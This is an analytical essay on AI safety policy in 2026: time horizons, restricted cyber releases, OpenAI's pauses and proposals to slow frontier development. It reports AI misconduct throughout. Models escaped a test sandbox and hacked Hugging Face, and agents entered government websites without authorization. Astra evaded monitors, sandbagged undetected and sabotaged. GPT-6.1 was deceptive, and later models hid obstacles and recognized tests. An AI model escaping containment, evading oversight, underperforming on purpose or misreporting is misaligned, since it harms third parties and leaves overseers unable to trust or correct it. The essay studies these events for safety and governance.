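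Measuring long tasks is hard, partly because having people do them is slow and expensive. METR (2026) reported in January that its suite had 31 tasks that took eight hours or more, and that it had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite. It has since added longer tasks. Multiplying task length by the same factor may also not always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Difficulty rose more regularly with length for tasks shorter than two minutes or longer than 30, which gives the formula some support for longer tasks, though mostly for tasks much shorter than a working month.

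Above all, task length is only a stand-in for danger. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and answers a computer can check. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that models do worse on messier work and that it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. Some dangers, such as giving a would-be attacker one missing piece of advice, may not involve a long task.

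A 50% success rate is also an arbitrary threshold. A hacker who needs to succeed only once in 20 tries has an 88% chance with a model that works 10% of the time. A model secretly working against its developer might need to be far more reliable, because one failure could expose it.

Google DeepMind has since published evidence that real work is much harder for its models than benchmarks suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the company's figures for Gemini 4 with a time horizon estimated from benchmarks. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimate was 41 times as long as the one Google found in its own work, and for OpenAI it was 33 times as long. If a dangerous task were as messy as office research, starting from a horizon one-fortieth as long would add 19 months of warning at METR's latest doubling time.

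This is reassuring about AI that takes over whole research projects, but less so about cyberattacks, because a hacker's model can check whether it has broken in. A company therefore needs tests that resemble each danger and cannot rely on a single horizon instead.

### Whether safety research can keep pace

Shah and colleagues want AI eventually to do the vast majority of the safety research. They think a jump in AI capabilities over a short time would then look like ordinary progress relative to the amount of thought that people and AI had put into preparing for it.

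Google DeepMind expects AI to speed up safety and capabilities research at roughly similar rates in the near future, because the two share many tasks. Both kinds of researchers write code for experiments, build datasets and train models to score other models' answers. The company leaves open whether the rates will stay similar in the longer run. It suggests investing more in AI for safety work if capabilities research speeds up more, but leaves the details for later.

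The first evidence on this is discouraging. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. Designing evaluations is a central part of safety research. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer quickly, and it is hard to check quickly whether a test would expose a deceptive model. But capabilities researchers also need judgment, for example to choose a new research direction, so the result does not show how large the imbalance will be.

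Even a moderate imbalance would matter. Suppose that 80% of capabilities work and 50% of safety work consists of tasks with checkable answers, and that AI does those tasks ten times faster and the others no faster. Capabilities research then goes 3.6 times as fast and safety research 1.8 times as fast. A warning time of 18 months shrinks to five. In those five months, safety researchers can do what would once have taken them nine, which is half of what they could have done in the original 18.

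The safety research also has to be trustworthy. Shah and colleagues rely on what they call bootstrapping, in which people align one AI system, that system helps align a more capable successor, and so on. They point out that the model must actually try its best. Monitoring and restricted access may stop a misaligned model from causing a disaster, but they cannot make it do good research, and people may not notice if it sabotages work that is hard to check. A mistake early in the chain could therefore affect every later system.

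Mowshowitz recalled that people worried about AI safety once wanted to avoid giving AI this job above all others, because it demands such good alignment and such wide understanding. "Nothing changed", he wrote, except that practical alternatives seemed to have run out. His objection means that continuity isn't enough for course correction, since a developer could see every intermediate system and still not have a reliable way to align the next. It doesn't show that bootstrapping will fail.

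### If progress does jump

Mowshowitz accepted that Google DeepMind should mostly plan for continuous progress, but he was not confident that progress would stay continuous. As in his reply to OpenAI, he pointed to earlier models that had seemed like jumps, and he expected more jumps once AI began to improve itself. He also thought the paper gave too little weight to the chance that a smoothly improving model would suddenly change its behavior, in which case the harm would come suddenly even though the risk had risen gradually.

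He wanted a plan in case an experiment at Google DeepMind produces a huge, unexpected leap. As he saw it, the existing plan was to "push the big red alarm button". Someone has to decide in advance who may push it, who must, and what happens next, because there will be little time and strong pressure not to push it. This plan could be much rougher than the main one. The company's reliance on approximate continuity makes it more important, because a developer that has deferred work on the most extreme dangers will be least prepared for them if the assumption fails.

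Mowshowitz also objected to deferring so much research, since some of it takes many years and dangers may come quickly even if they come in a foreseeable order. Shah and colleagues agree that slower, more fundamental work is worth doing, but they leave it out of their plan, which is designed for methods that a company can apply at short notice. Mowshowitz thought Google was well placed to do more of this work, and he did not expect universities to do it instead.

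### Competitors outside the plan

Shah and colleagues use the term "structural risks" for harms that arise from the interaction of several people, organizations or AI systems when no single one is at fault. They leave these risks out of the paper because preventing them usually requires new norms or institutions. They therefore do not address how competition between developers would affect their plan, though they recognize that one company's restraint or safeguards may achieve little if others do not do the same. They say governance is at least as important as the technical work.

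This is a reasonable limit for a technical paper, though it leaves the assumption about competitors unresolved. But the technical argument also depends partly on competition, because approximate continuity implies smooth gains only if computation and research effort grow fairly gradually. In a race, a company that falls behind may suddenly move all its chips to one large training run, or hand its research to AI before it knows how to check the results. Approximate continuity also sets no limit on the speed of progress, which slower development would address. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, backed a call for slower development in September 2026.

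## 2026: Restricted releases and slowed development

OpenAI had first released GPT-3 to selected customers but opened ChatGPT to almost anyone. In 2026, developers began choosing their first users again because their models had become good at breaking into computer systems. By August, OpenAI was slowing training as well as release.

### Selected customers first

In December 2025, OpenAI warned that its next models would probably reach the High level for cyberattack skill. It was privately testing Aardvark, a tool that looks for security gaps in software, and developers had to apply to use it, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI first released a model that it treated as High in February 2026, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

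Anthropic limited access to its Mythos models for the same reason. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, Anthropic released a safer version of its most cyber-capable model in June 2026. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with this release.

A company can limit who uses a model or what the model will do. A list of approved users fails if one of them is dishonest or careless with a password. Built-in refusals hinder legitimate security work and fail if someone finds a way around them.

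On June 24, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the US government wanted the company to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, to a short list of trusted partners before releasing it more widely. During this preview, the government would be "approving access customer by customer". Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, traces the request to conversations with two government offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy. The concern was that such a capable model could be misused. Stan calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

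The government had no settled procedure for reviewing models before release. In early August it briefed some companies on a framework for these reviews, but Axios reported that the companies still didn't know how long a review would take or who would carry it out.

Restricting access makes misuse less likely, but the company also learns less from the release. Suppose a fault appears once in a million tasks. If a hundred trusted partners run a thousand tasks each, there is only about a 10% chance that any of them will see it. Trusted partners are also unlikely to reveal how criminals would use a model. OpenAI learned about spam for dubious medical products because spammers used GPT-3, but spammers would not have been approved for the restricted release of GPT-5.6. Accepting this loss is reasonable when the first misuse could be a serious attack, but the company then needs another way to find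 problems it hasn't thought of.

### A head start for defenders

The main argument for selected access is that defenders should get strong models before attackers do. A model that can find an unknown flaw in a browser can help a criminal exploit it or help the browser's maker fix it. If the maker gets the model first, it can find the flaw and send users a fix, so an attacker who later gets an equally good model will find less to exploit. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give defenders a real but possibly temporary advantage.

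Some evidence suggests that this can work. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tested it on 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs programs on web pages. During the test, the model also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported, and OpenAI began disclosing them to the software's maintainers.

How much defenders gain depends on how soon rivals catch up. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and defenders can fix 100 a month. If attackers get a comparable model after three months, 700 flaws remain, compared with 100 if it takes them nine months. In practice more would remain, because a fix protects only people who install it.

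OpenAI doesn't expect a long lead. It wrote in its cybersecurity action plan that advanced cyber capabilities were unlikely to stay within a few American laboratories for long, because techniques spread and competitors adapt. By late August it was predicting that many of other developers' models, including open-source ones, would soon match the models it had been testing. OpenAI gave reasons for assuming that rivals would catch up, but it gave no date.

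Who should get access depends heavily on how far behind rivals are. If they are two years behind, a company can vet its users carefully and still leave defenders plenty of time, but if they are only three months behind, two months of vetting uses up most of the lead. A short lead is therefore a reason to give many defenders access at once, though this makes it more likely that an attacker gets access too.

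Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Clem Delangue, who runs the AI company Hugging Face, called for broad access for "every defender, everywhere" and said that safety would not be solved by "any single company working in secret". He has a point, since a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains important software is unlikely to be on any developer's list of trusted partners. But it is hard to give every defender access without also giving it to some people who only claim to be defenders.

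The argument also covers only what people do with a model. A head start for defenders does little about a model that attacks someone without being told to, and a model had already done this to Delangue's company when he spoke.

### OpenAI pauses training

In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI models escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident", as Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model mainly responsible was a research-only model that the company had never intended to release.

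Astra was not involved, but it soon raised a similar concern. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, meaning able to break into many well-protected systems without human help. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of tests. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, without waiting for a firm finding. Axios thought this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing progress on its own model because of cyber concerns.

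OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and paused its largest planned training run for longer. Meanwhile, it isolated its research systems more strongly, cut more of them off from the internet, and checked each kind of work before allowing it to resume. It moved safety research to the new systems first. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research".

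OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which had previously concentrated on internal deployments and frontier training runs and had not covered every test in which a model used tools. In the new system, small detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it writes and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In July, about eight days passed between the start of the intrusion and OpenAI's alarm, so this would be much faster, though an hour is still a long time in a computer attack. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

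OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28 and confirmed on September 1 that Astra was Critical. Working with experts, the model had found new flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI still thought its safeguards were good enough for release, and *Path to Astra* gives several reasons. One is that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test that tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, 20 attempts would have an 83% chance of getting at least one answer. OpenAI therefore also relies on separate programs that look for abuse, and on stricter limits for accounts it considers risky.

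To check whether the model itself would misbehave, OpenAI built tests based on the Hugging Face incident. It gave models the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the breach and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to selected organizations on September 3 and planned to give paying ChatGPT customers and developers access within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI restricted the model's strongest cyberattack capabilities for much longer, allowing only a small group of testers to use them, though it planned to extend access to more defenders.

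OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, also reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. The model had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI had seen no sign of hidden messages in ordinary text, and Astra broke safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. But many of the new safeguards depend on monitoring, so OpenAI was relying more on monitoring even though it had become less reliable.

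### One model shelved, another released

OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models again in late September, about a month after restarting the large run. It had disclosed cases in which AI agents exceeded their instructions, including by entering government websites without authorization. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company promised to resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

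On September 28, OpenAI announced that it would hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in finishing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorized behavior. The model was also more prone to deception than earlier ones, as Jackson (2026) wrote in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*.

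OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reported that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work. According to OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The delay seems to have restored roughly the standard of behavior OpenAI had accepted in September, but it didn't reverse the decline in how well the models could be monitored.

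These decisions bear on the assumption that competition makes it pointless to pause alone. Anthropic had used that argument in February to drop its promise to pause. OpenAI then paused alone in August and still released Astra less than a month after announcing the delay. On September 23, Altman told the UN Security Council, "We have unilaterally slowed down in the past", and said OpenAI would do it again (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). A leading company can evidently pause for a few weeks and stay competitive, but it is less clear that it would pause for many months, given what Altman told staff in October about keeping OpenAI's competitive position.

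### Harm before release

Iterative deployment relies on lessons from released models, but the Hugging Face incident involved a model that OpenAI never meant to release. Approving GPT-5.6's customers one by one would not have prevented the incident. Hugging Face could not adapt to the model because it didn't know the model existed.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents in which their models accessed real organizations' systems during tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

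OpenAI responded on November 18 with *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides the danger into three stages. During research, the company keeps models in isolated environments. When it uses them internally, it tests their alignment and monitors them closely. After release, it also has to protect against misuse by the public. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI now monitors every internal use that involves tools, because the incident had shown that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models. In March 2025, OpenAI had concluded that deployment helps safety. That may still be true, but by November 2026 a model had to pass through two dangerous stages, research and internal use, before OpenAI could learn anything from its public use.

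The older argument can still be partly defended. After testing its existing protections against the incident, OpenAI believed that those it then used on released models would have prevented it. Experience from public releases may therefore have helped produce protections that would also have worked inside the company. But OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards to measure what the models could do. Testing for a dangerous ability can therefore be one of the most dangerous things a company does with a model, and isolation and monitoring have to make up for the protections that the testers removed.

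A company can also learn gradually without releasing anything, as OpenAI did when it corrected its model for long tasks during limited internal use. This exposes fewer people, and the company can stop the model quickly. But outsiders can't report problems with the model, and the public gets no practice with it. Holding a model back can even increase the danger if staff use it internally for longer. OpenAI avoided some of this in August by slowing research and release together.

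At the United Nations, Altman proposed the stricter rule that companies should not train models unless they can make a strong case that the models will stay under human control. He said even a 0.1% risk of catastrophe was unacceptable. Iterative deployment provides much of its evidence after training, but this rule requires the evidence beforehand, so a company has to get it from smaller models. OpenAI did this in August, when it carried out smaller training runs and tests before resuming its largest run. This evidence is useful only if the larger model behaves much like the smaller ones, so the stricter rule still depends on a form of continuity.

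### Whether the warnings worked

The events of August and September can be seen as a success for the frameworks. OpenAI had defined Critical before any of its models reached that level. When it could no longer rule out that one had, it told the public and the government, stopped some of its work and accepted expensive delays. It developed new tests based on the breach and later, before any customer could use it, held back a model that had failed its alignment tests.

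The Hugging Face incident itself looks much worse, because OpenAI had some warning but didn't understand it in time. An OpenAI team had seen some of the models' unauthorized behavior in late May, about six weeks before the breach. But the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant that behavior was, and OpenAI resumed testing. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's own alarm went off three days later, and the company connected the two events on July 20.

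OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", although the models did some harm when they gained control of another company's server and obtained some private data. The harm was limited, and OpenAI had time to learn from it. If the first clear warning had been an attack on a hospital network or a power grid, the same response would have come too late for the victims.

GPT-6.1 is the best evidence that warnings can work, because OpenAI's tests found the problem before release. Astra is a less clear case, because OpenAI cited both the breach and Astra's test results as reasons for slowing down, and it is hard to know whether the test results alone would have been enough. The September pause is less encouraging still, since it followed more unauthorized access after OpenAI had already strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI did stop when it had strong evidence, but twice that summer and autumn, part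 of that evidence was that AI agents had already entered systems without authorization.

Outside experts mostly welcomed the decision on GPT-6.1 but didn't want to leave such decisions to OpenAI. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative called it "great news" that a company would stop a release, and asked for independent oversight. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem doesn't necessarily remove the cause. This is a reason for caution about Astra's perfect score on the traps. OpenAI designed them around an incident it already understood, so the score is weaker evidence about kinds of misbehavior nobody has seen yet.

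Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield thought slowing down was the wrong goal and wanted governments to set enforceable limits. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared GPT-6.1 to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, which nobody would think of selling. He added that testing AI agents one at a time can't always predict how a group of them will behave. He would slow deployment but continue the research needed to understand the risks. Slower deployment would protect customers from a model like GPT-6.1, but it would not have protected Hugging Face, which was harmed by the research itself.

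Jackson credited OpenAI with holding the model back but argued that a private company should not decide whether the public gets a potentially dangerous product. Altman promised to give outside researchers "employee level" access to evaluate safety, but the pilot program OpenAI announced in November appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Outsiders can test a released model themselves, but they need this kind of access to learn what a model does during training.

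## 2026: Developers ask for a coordinated slowdown

OpenAI slowed its research on its own in August 2026. By mid-September, both OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for the whole industry to slow down. A company that asks for this has to say what its rivals would do without an agreement and why an agreement would change that. The developers now had to argue openly about the competitor assumption, which earlier documents had mostly left implicit.

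### Why Amodei thought nobody could stop

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, Amodei wrote that stopping AI development, or even slowing it substantially, was untenable because the method for building powerful AI is simple, its economic and military value is enormous, and nobody could enforce a halt. If one company held back, he argued, others would build powerful AI almost as fast, and if every company in the democracies did, authoritarian countries would carry on. Anthropic had assumed much the same in 2023, but Amodei now gave reasons for the assumption and applied it to countries as well as companies.

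These are good reasons to think that rivals would continue, but weaker reasons to think they would go almost as fast, since a trailing company may depend on the leader's ideas and models, or on investors the leader has excited.

Amodei did think a modest slowdown was possible, because democracies could deny authoritarian states advanced chips and the machines that make them, then use the extra lead to build AI more carefully. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for such remedies than for its warnings.

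In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for binding rules modeled on aviation safety. Qualified outsiders would test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If a model presented an unacceptable risk, the government could block its release, but the company could still train it and use it internally. Amodei did not ask anyone to slow down. He thought stricter measures might become necessary, perhaps soon, if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than airplanes, but he did not want to go further than the evidence supported.

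He was more worried about falling behind. A country three years behind in AI, he wrote, could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He wanted democracies to share chips, deny them to adversaries, and admit other countries that met their standards. The comparison shows why a three-year gap would matter, but it is little help in judging the few months that a short slowdown would put at risk. Anthropic argued elsewhere that democracies had a substantial lead in computing power and mainly had to avoid squandering it. If so, they could also delay somewhat and stay ahead.

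### The employees' letter

On July 28, more than a thousand employees of AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted signatures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta on the first day, and the total later reached 1,171. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

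They wrote that leading companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They said society might need "the option to buy time", but each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody had the tools to deliberately slow frontier AI development as a whole. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools.

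The employees did not yet ask for a slowdown. They shared Amodei's premise about competition. He had concluded from the lack of enforcement that a halt was impossible, but they treated that lack as a technical and political problem people could work on. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, added that he wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate even before the government got involved.

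### OpenAI's September statement

Pachocki soon went further and wrote that the rapid rise of machine intelligence called for "extreme caution". Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, quoted this on September 9 in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, which set out the company's policy. Lehane wrote that developers should put certain safety standards first if they could not meet them without slowing the growth of capabilities. OpenAI wanted mandatory national rules, voluntary standards in the meantime, and international agreement on when development should slow or stop.

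In 2023, OpenAI thought developers would probably need to slow down at critical junctures but didn't say who would call for a slowdown. Lehane partly addressed this by proposing that governments develop common measurements and shared safety standards. The statement still didn't specify what result would require a slowdown, and the voluntary effort would depend on other laboratories joining.

OpenAI also endorsed four California bills, including some it had not supported before. Lehane said the company had reconsidered because of the "recent jump in capabilities". OpenAI had expected continuous progress in 2025. A jump is compatible with approximately continuous progress if the company's inputs had also grown quickly, but laws had plainly not kept up.

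### What changed Amodei's mind

Three days later, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he wrote that companies had to improve their models more slowly. He had come to this view because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, as it helped to build its successors, and because OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. He worried that within six to 12 months, a more capable group of AI agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

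Both reasons concern the danger. Neither makes rivals more likely to cooperate, so they don't refute the argument he had made in January, but they make accepting it riskier.

His plan had three steps. First, each company would admit outside evaluators with almost the same access as employees. Anthropic promised to do this even if others didn't. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Third, democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance. The evaluators come first because a company can't rely on the others' promises to slow down unless it can check that they are keeping them.

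Amodei also explained why he had not wanted a pause in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying them to prevent such behavior would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models were "an almost endless gold mine" for this research. He thought that an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

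The point about 2023 is only partly convincing. Researchers Alexander had spoken to said there was plenty to do at the time, and Anthropic's own research into how small models work internally later proved useful. The point about 2026 is much stronger, and it also weakens Anthropic's original reason for staying at the frontier, because safety researchers have less need of the next model if current ones can occupy them for years.

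### Who agreed

Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably within days (Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also agreed, but that Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, had dissented two days before the essay appeared. The US and Chinese governments did not join in. *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* (White) described mixed reactions from policymakers around the world.

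The heads of the main American developers all said publicly that they would accept a slower pace, which is the best evidence so far against the view that rivals would race ahead. But none of them had to agree to a particular speed, so a company could support the principle and still reject every specific limit. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained that "no one knows what that means", because nobody had settled how to define or enforce a slower pace.

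### The November proposal

On November 30, Amodei answered part of this complaint in a second essay. He proposed five elements for a federal law, most of which Lifland quotes at length:

1. A company would assess the risks each time it began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test the models. The government could block a release, and also internal training or use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
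3. Every frontier company would have to admit outside evaluators with roughly the access of employees.
4. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve future models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially.
5. Models that reached certain levels of capability could not go into training or use without matching improvements in safety and security.

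The largest change since June is that the government could intervene before a model is released. The June plan would not have covered a model like the one that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI never intended to release it. Under the November plan, regulators would learn about such a model when its training began and could stop it.

Amodei had also become less willing to let federal law replace state law. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would have let a federal law override state laws on the specific safety functions it covered. By November, Amodei wanted federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas.

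The second and fifth elements depend on someone judging whether a model is safe enough. Lifland supports the power to block models but expects the judgments to be contested, because the science of assessing these risks is still poor. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Inspectors can measure computing power much more easily than safety. But a cap would restrain careful and careless companies equally and, unlike Amodei's rule, would give neither a reason to improve its safeguards.

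### How much time the wait would gain

The waiting period is meant to slow the loop in which each model helps build the next. Research continues during the wait because staff can keep using the previous model. Suppose a company finishes a new model every 90 days, and each makes research 50% faster than the last. Without a wait, the company does as much research in those 90 days as it would have done in 135 days at the old speed. With a 60-day wait, it works at the old speed for 60 days and the new speed for 30, which is equivalent to 105 days at the old speed. Waiting for two-thirds of the time therefore reduces its progress by 22%.

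More detailed models also show fairly modest delays. Lifland estimates that the proposed 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting group's model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. These results are not independent and the uncertainty is wide, but both are well short of the year or two Amodei hoped to gain. In Gould and Bostock's results, each day of waiting delays superintelligence by about two days, so a one-year delay would require a wait of roughly six months for every model. The other parts of Amodei's proposal could add more time, but how much depends on where regulators set the thresholds.

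The wait applies only to a model with "significantly greater capabilities" than earlier ones. A company could avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none significant alone. Lifland's estimate generously assumes that the rule would cover every such step.

### What the wait could reveal

In two or three months, testers can find many ordinary faults. They can look for ways around a model's refusals, compare its behavior with its predecessor's, and let outside evaluators repeat the company's tests. OpenAI took only about a month to establish that Astra was Critical.

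In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) expects short tests to miss problems that arise when many agents work together, when tasks are very long, or when a model builds up memories. If a fault usually appears in the third month of a project, a 60-day test will not find it, however careful the testers are. Delaying deployment also can't expose a model that behaves well because it recognizes the test, unless testers can examine more than its behavior. The results of the test also can't show how the next model will behave.

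Amodei's rule also doesn't require anyone to use the time for testing. It bars only one kind of use of the new model, research that makes later models more capable, so a company could obey it while doing very little safety work. annawang would instead forbid all internal use except safety testing until a fixed number of days after the company registers the exact model with an auditor. This is better suited to finding faults, but it would also delay useful work, such as using the new model to repair the company's security.

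Testing has its own dangers. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, so similar tests during a waiting period could have produced it. OpenAI had weeks of warning before the attack but didn't understand the warning, which is a reason to value the evaluators in Amodei's plan at least as much as the wait.

### What one company did alone

Anthropic began to follow some of these rules on its own. It delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. The delay helped the company move staff to security work, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. No incident caused the delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models.

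However, Anthropic promised a waiting period of only 14 days, as an experiment that it might extend. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometers an hour to 85, when the only safe course is to stop. Lifland's modeling gives a more favorable estimate of the 14-day wait, which if kept up would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The estimate for the pretraining delay is only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low.

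Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei considered six weeks a long delay because the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because a company can lose customers if its model is late, even if its research hardly slows. The public gains time only if the research slows.

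The difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 days roughly indicates how much time Anthropic thinks it can give up alone. When the leaders are a few months apart, a company that waited 90 days with each model could lose most of its lead. This is consistent with the argument Anthropic made in February for dropping its promise to pause. But Anthropic now sees some value in slowing down alone. It accepts a delay smaller than its lead and wants the law to require the rest.

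Amodei also hopes that others will copy Anthropic. He wrote that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies become much more interested in a practice after a few people mention it. This is the first mechanism he has offered for the "race to the top" that is based on some experience. Mowshowitz likes it but worries that candidates may name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. It also probably works best for practices that require little sacrifice, since a rival may add a safety report to please recruits but is unlikely to delay its best model for them.

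Amodei admitted that the race to the top works better for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the field. He expects rival American companies to respond to example and law, and rival authoritarian states mainly to a shortage of chips.

### Agreements among companies

If several companies slowed down together, none would fall behind the others, but antitrust law makes this risky. It generally disfavors agreements between competitors to limit what they sell, and a joint promise to delay better models can look like one. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety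 talks, though Altman had said safety work need not wait for one.

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an exemption a ruse and argued that companies could hold safety talks under a suitable structure instead. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for companies that want to share test methods or warn each other about a flaw, but it would probably help less with a joint limit on the speed of progress, which the slowdown needs and customers have most reason to object to. A law that sets the same limit for everyone would avoid most of this problem, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of agreeing with each other.

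### Regulatory capture

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies ask for rules that protect them from competitors. Karpf had raised a related objection in September. He agreed that a commercial race could make the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares. If a leading company persuades everyone to slow down equally, it keeps its lead. Karpf didn't think the industry should police itself.

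Some parts of the plan count against the charge. Amodei would apply the rules only to companies at or near the frontier, so small startups would be exempt. He also opposed broad limits on the states and wrote that obeying the new law should not shield a company from liability for harm, whereas a company seeking protection would usually ask Congress to override stricter state laws and limit lawsuits. The company with the best new model would also lose the most from the waiting period.

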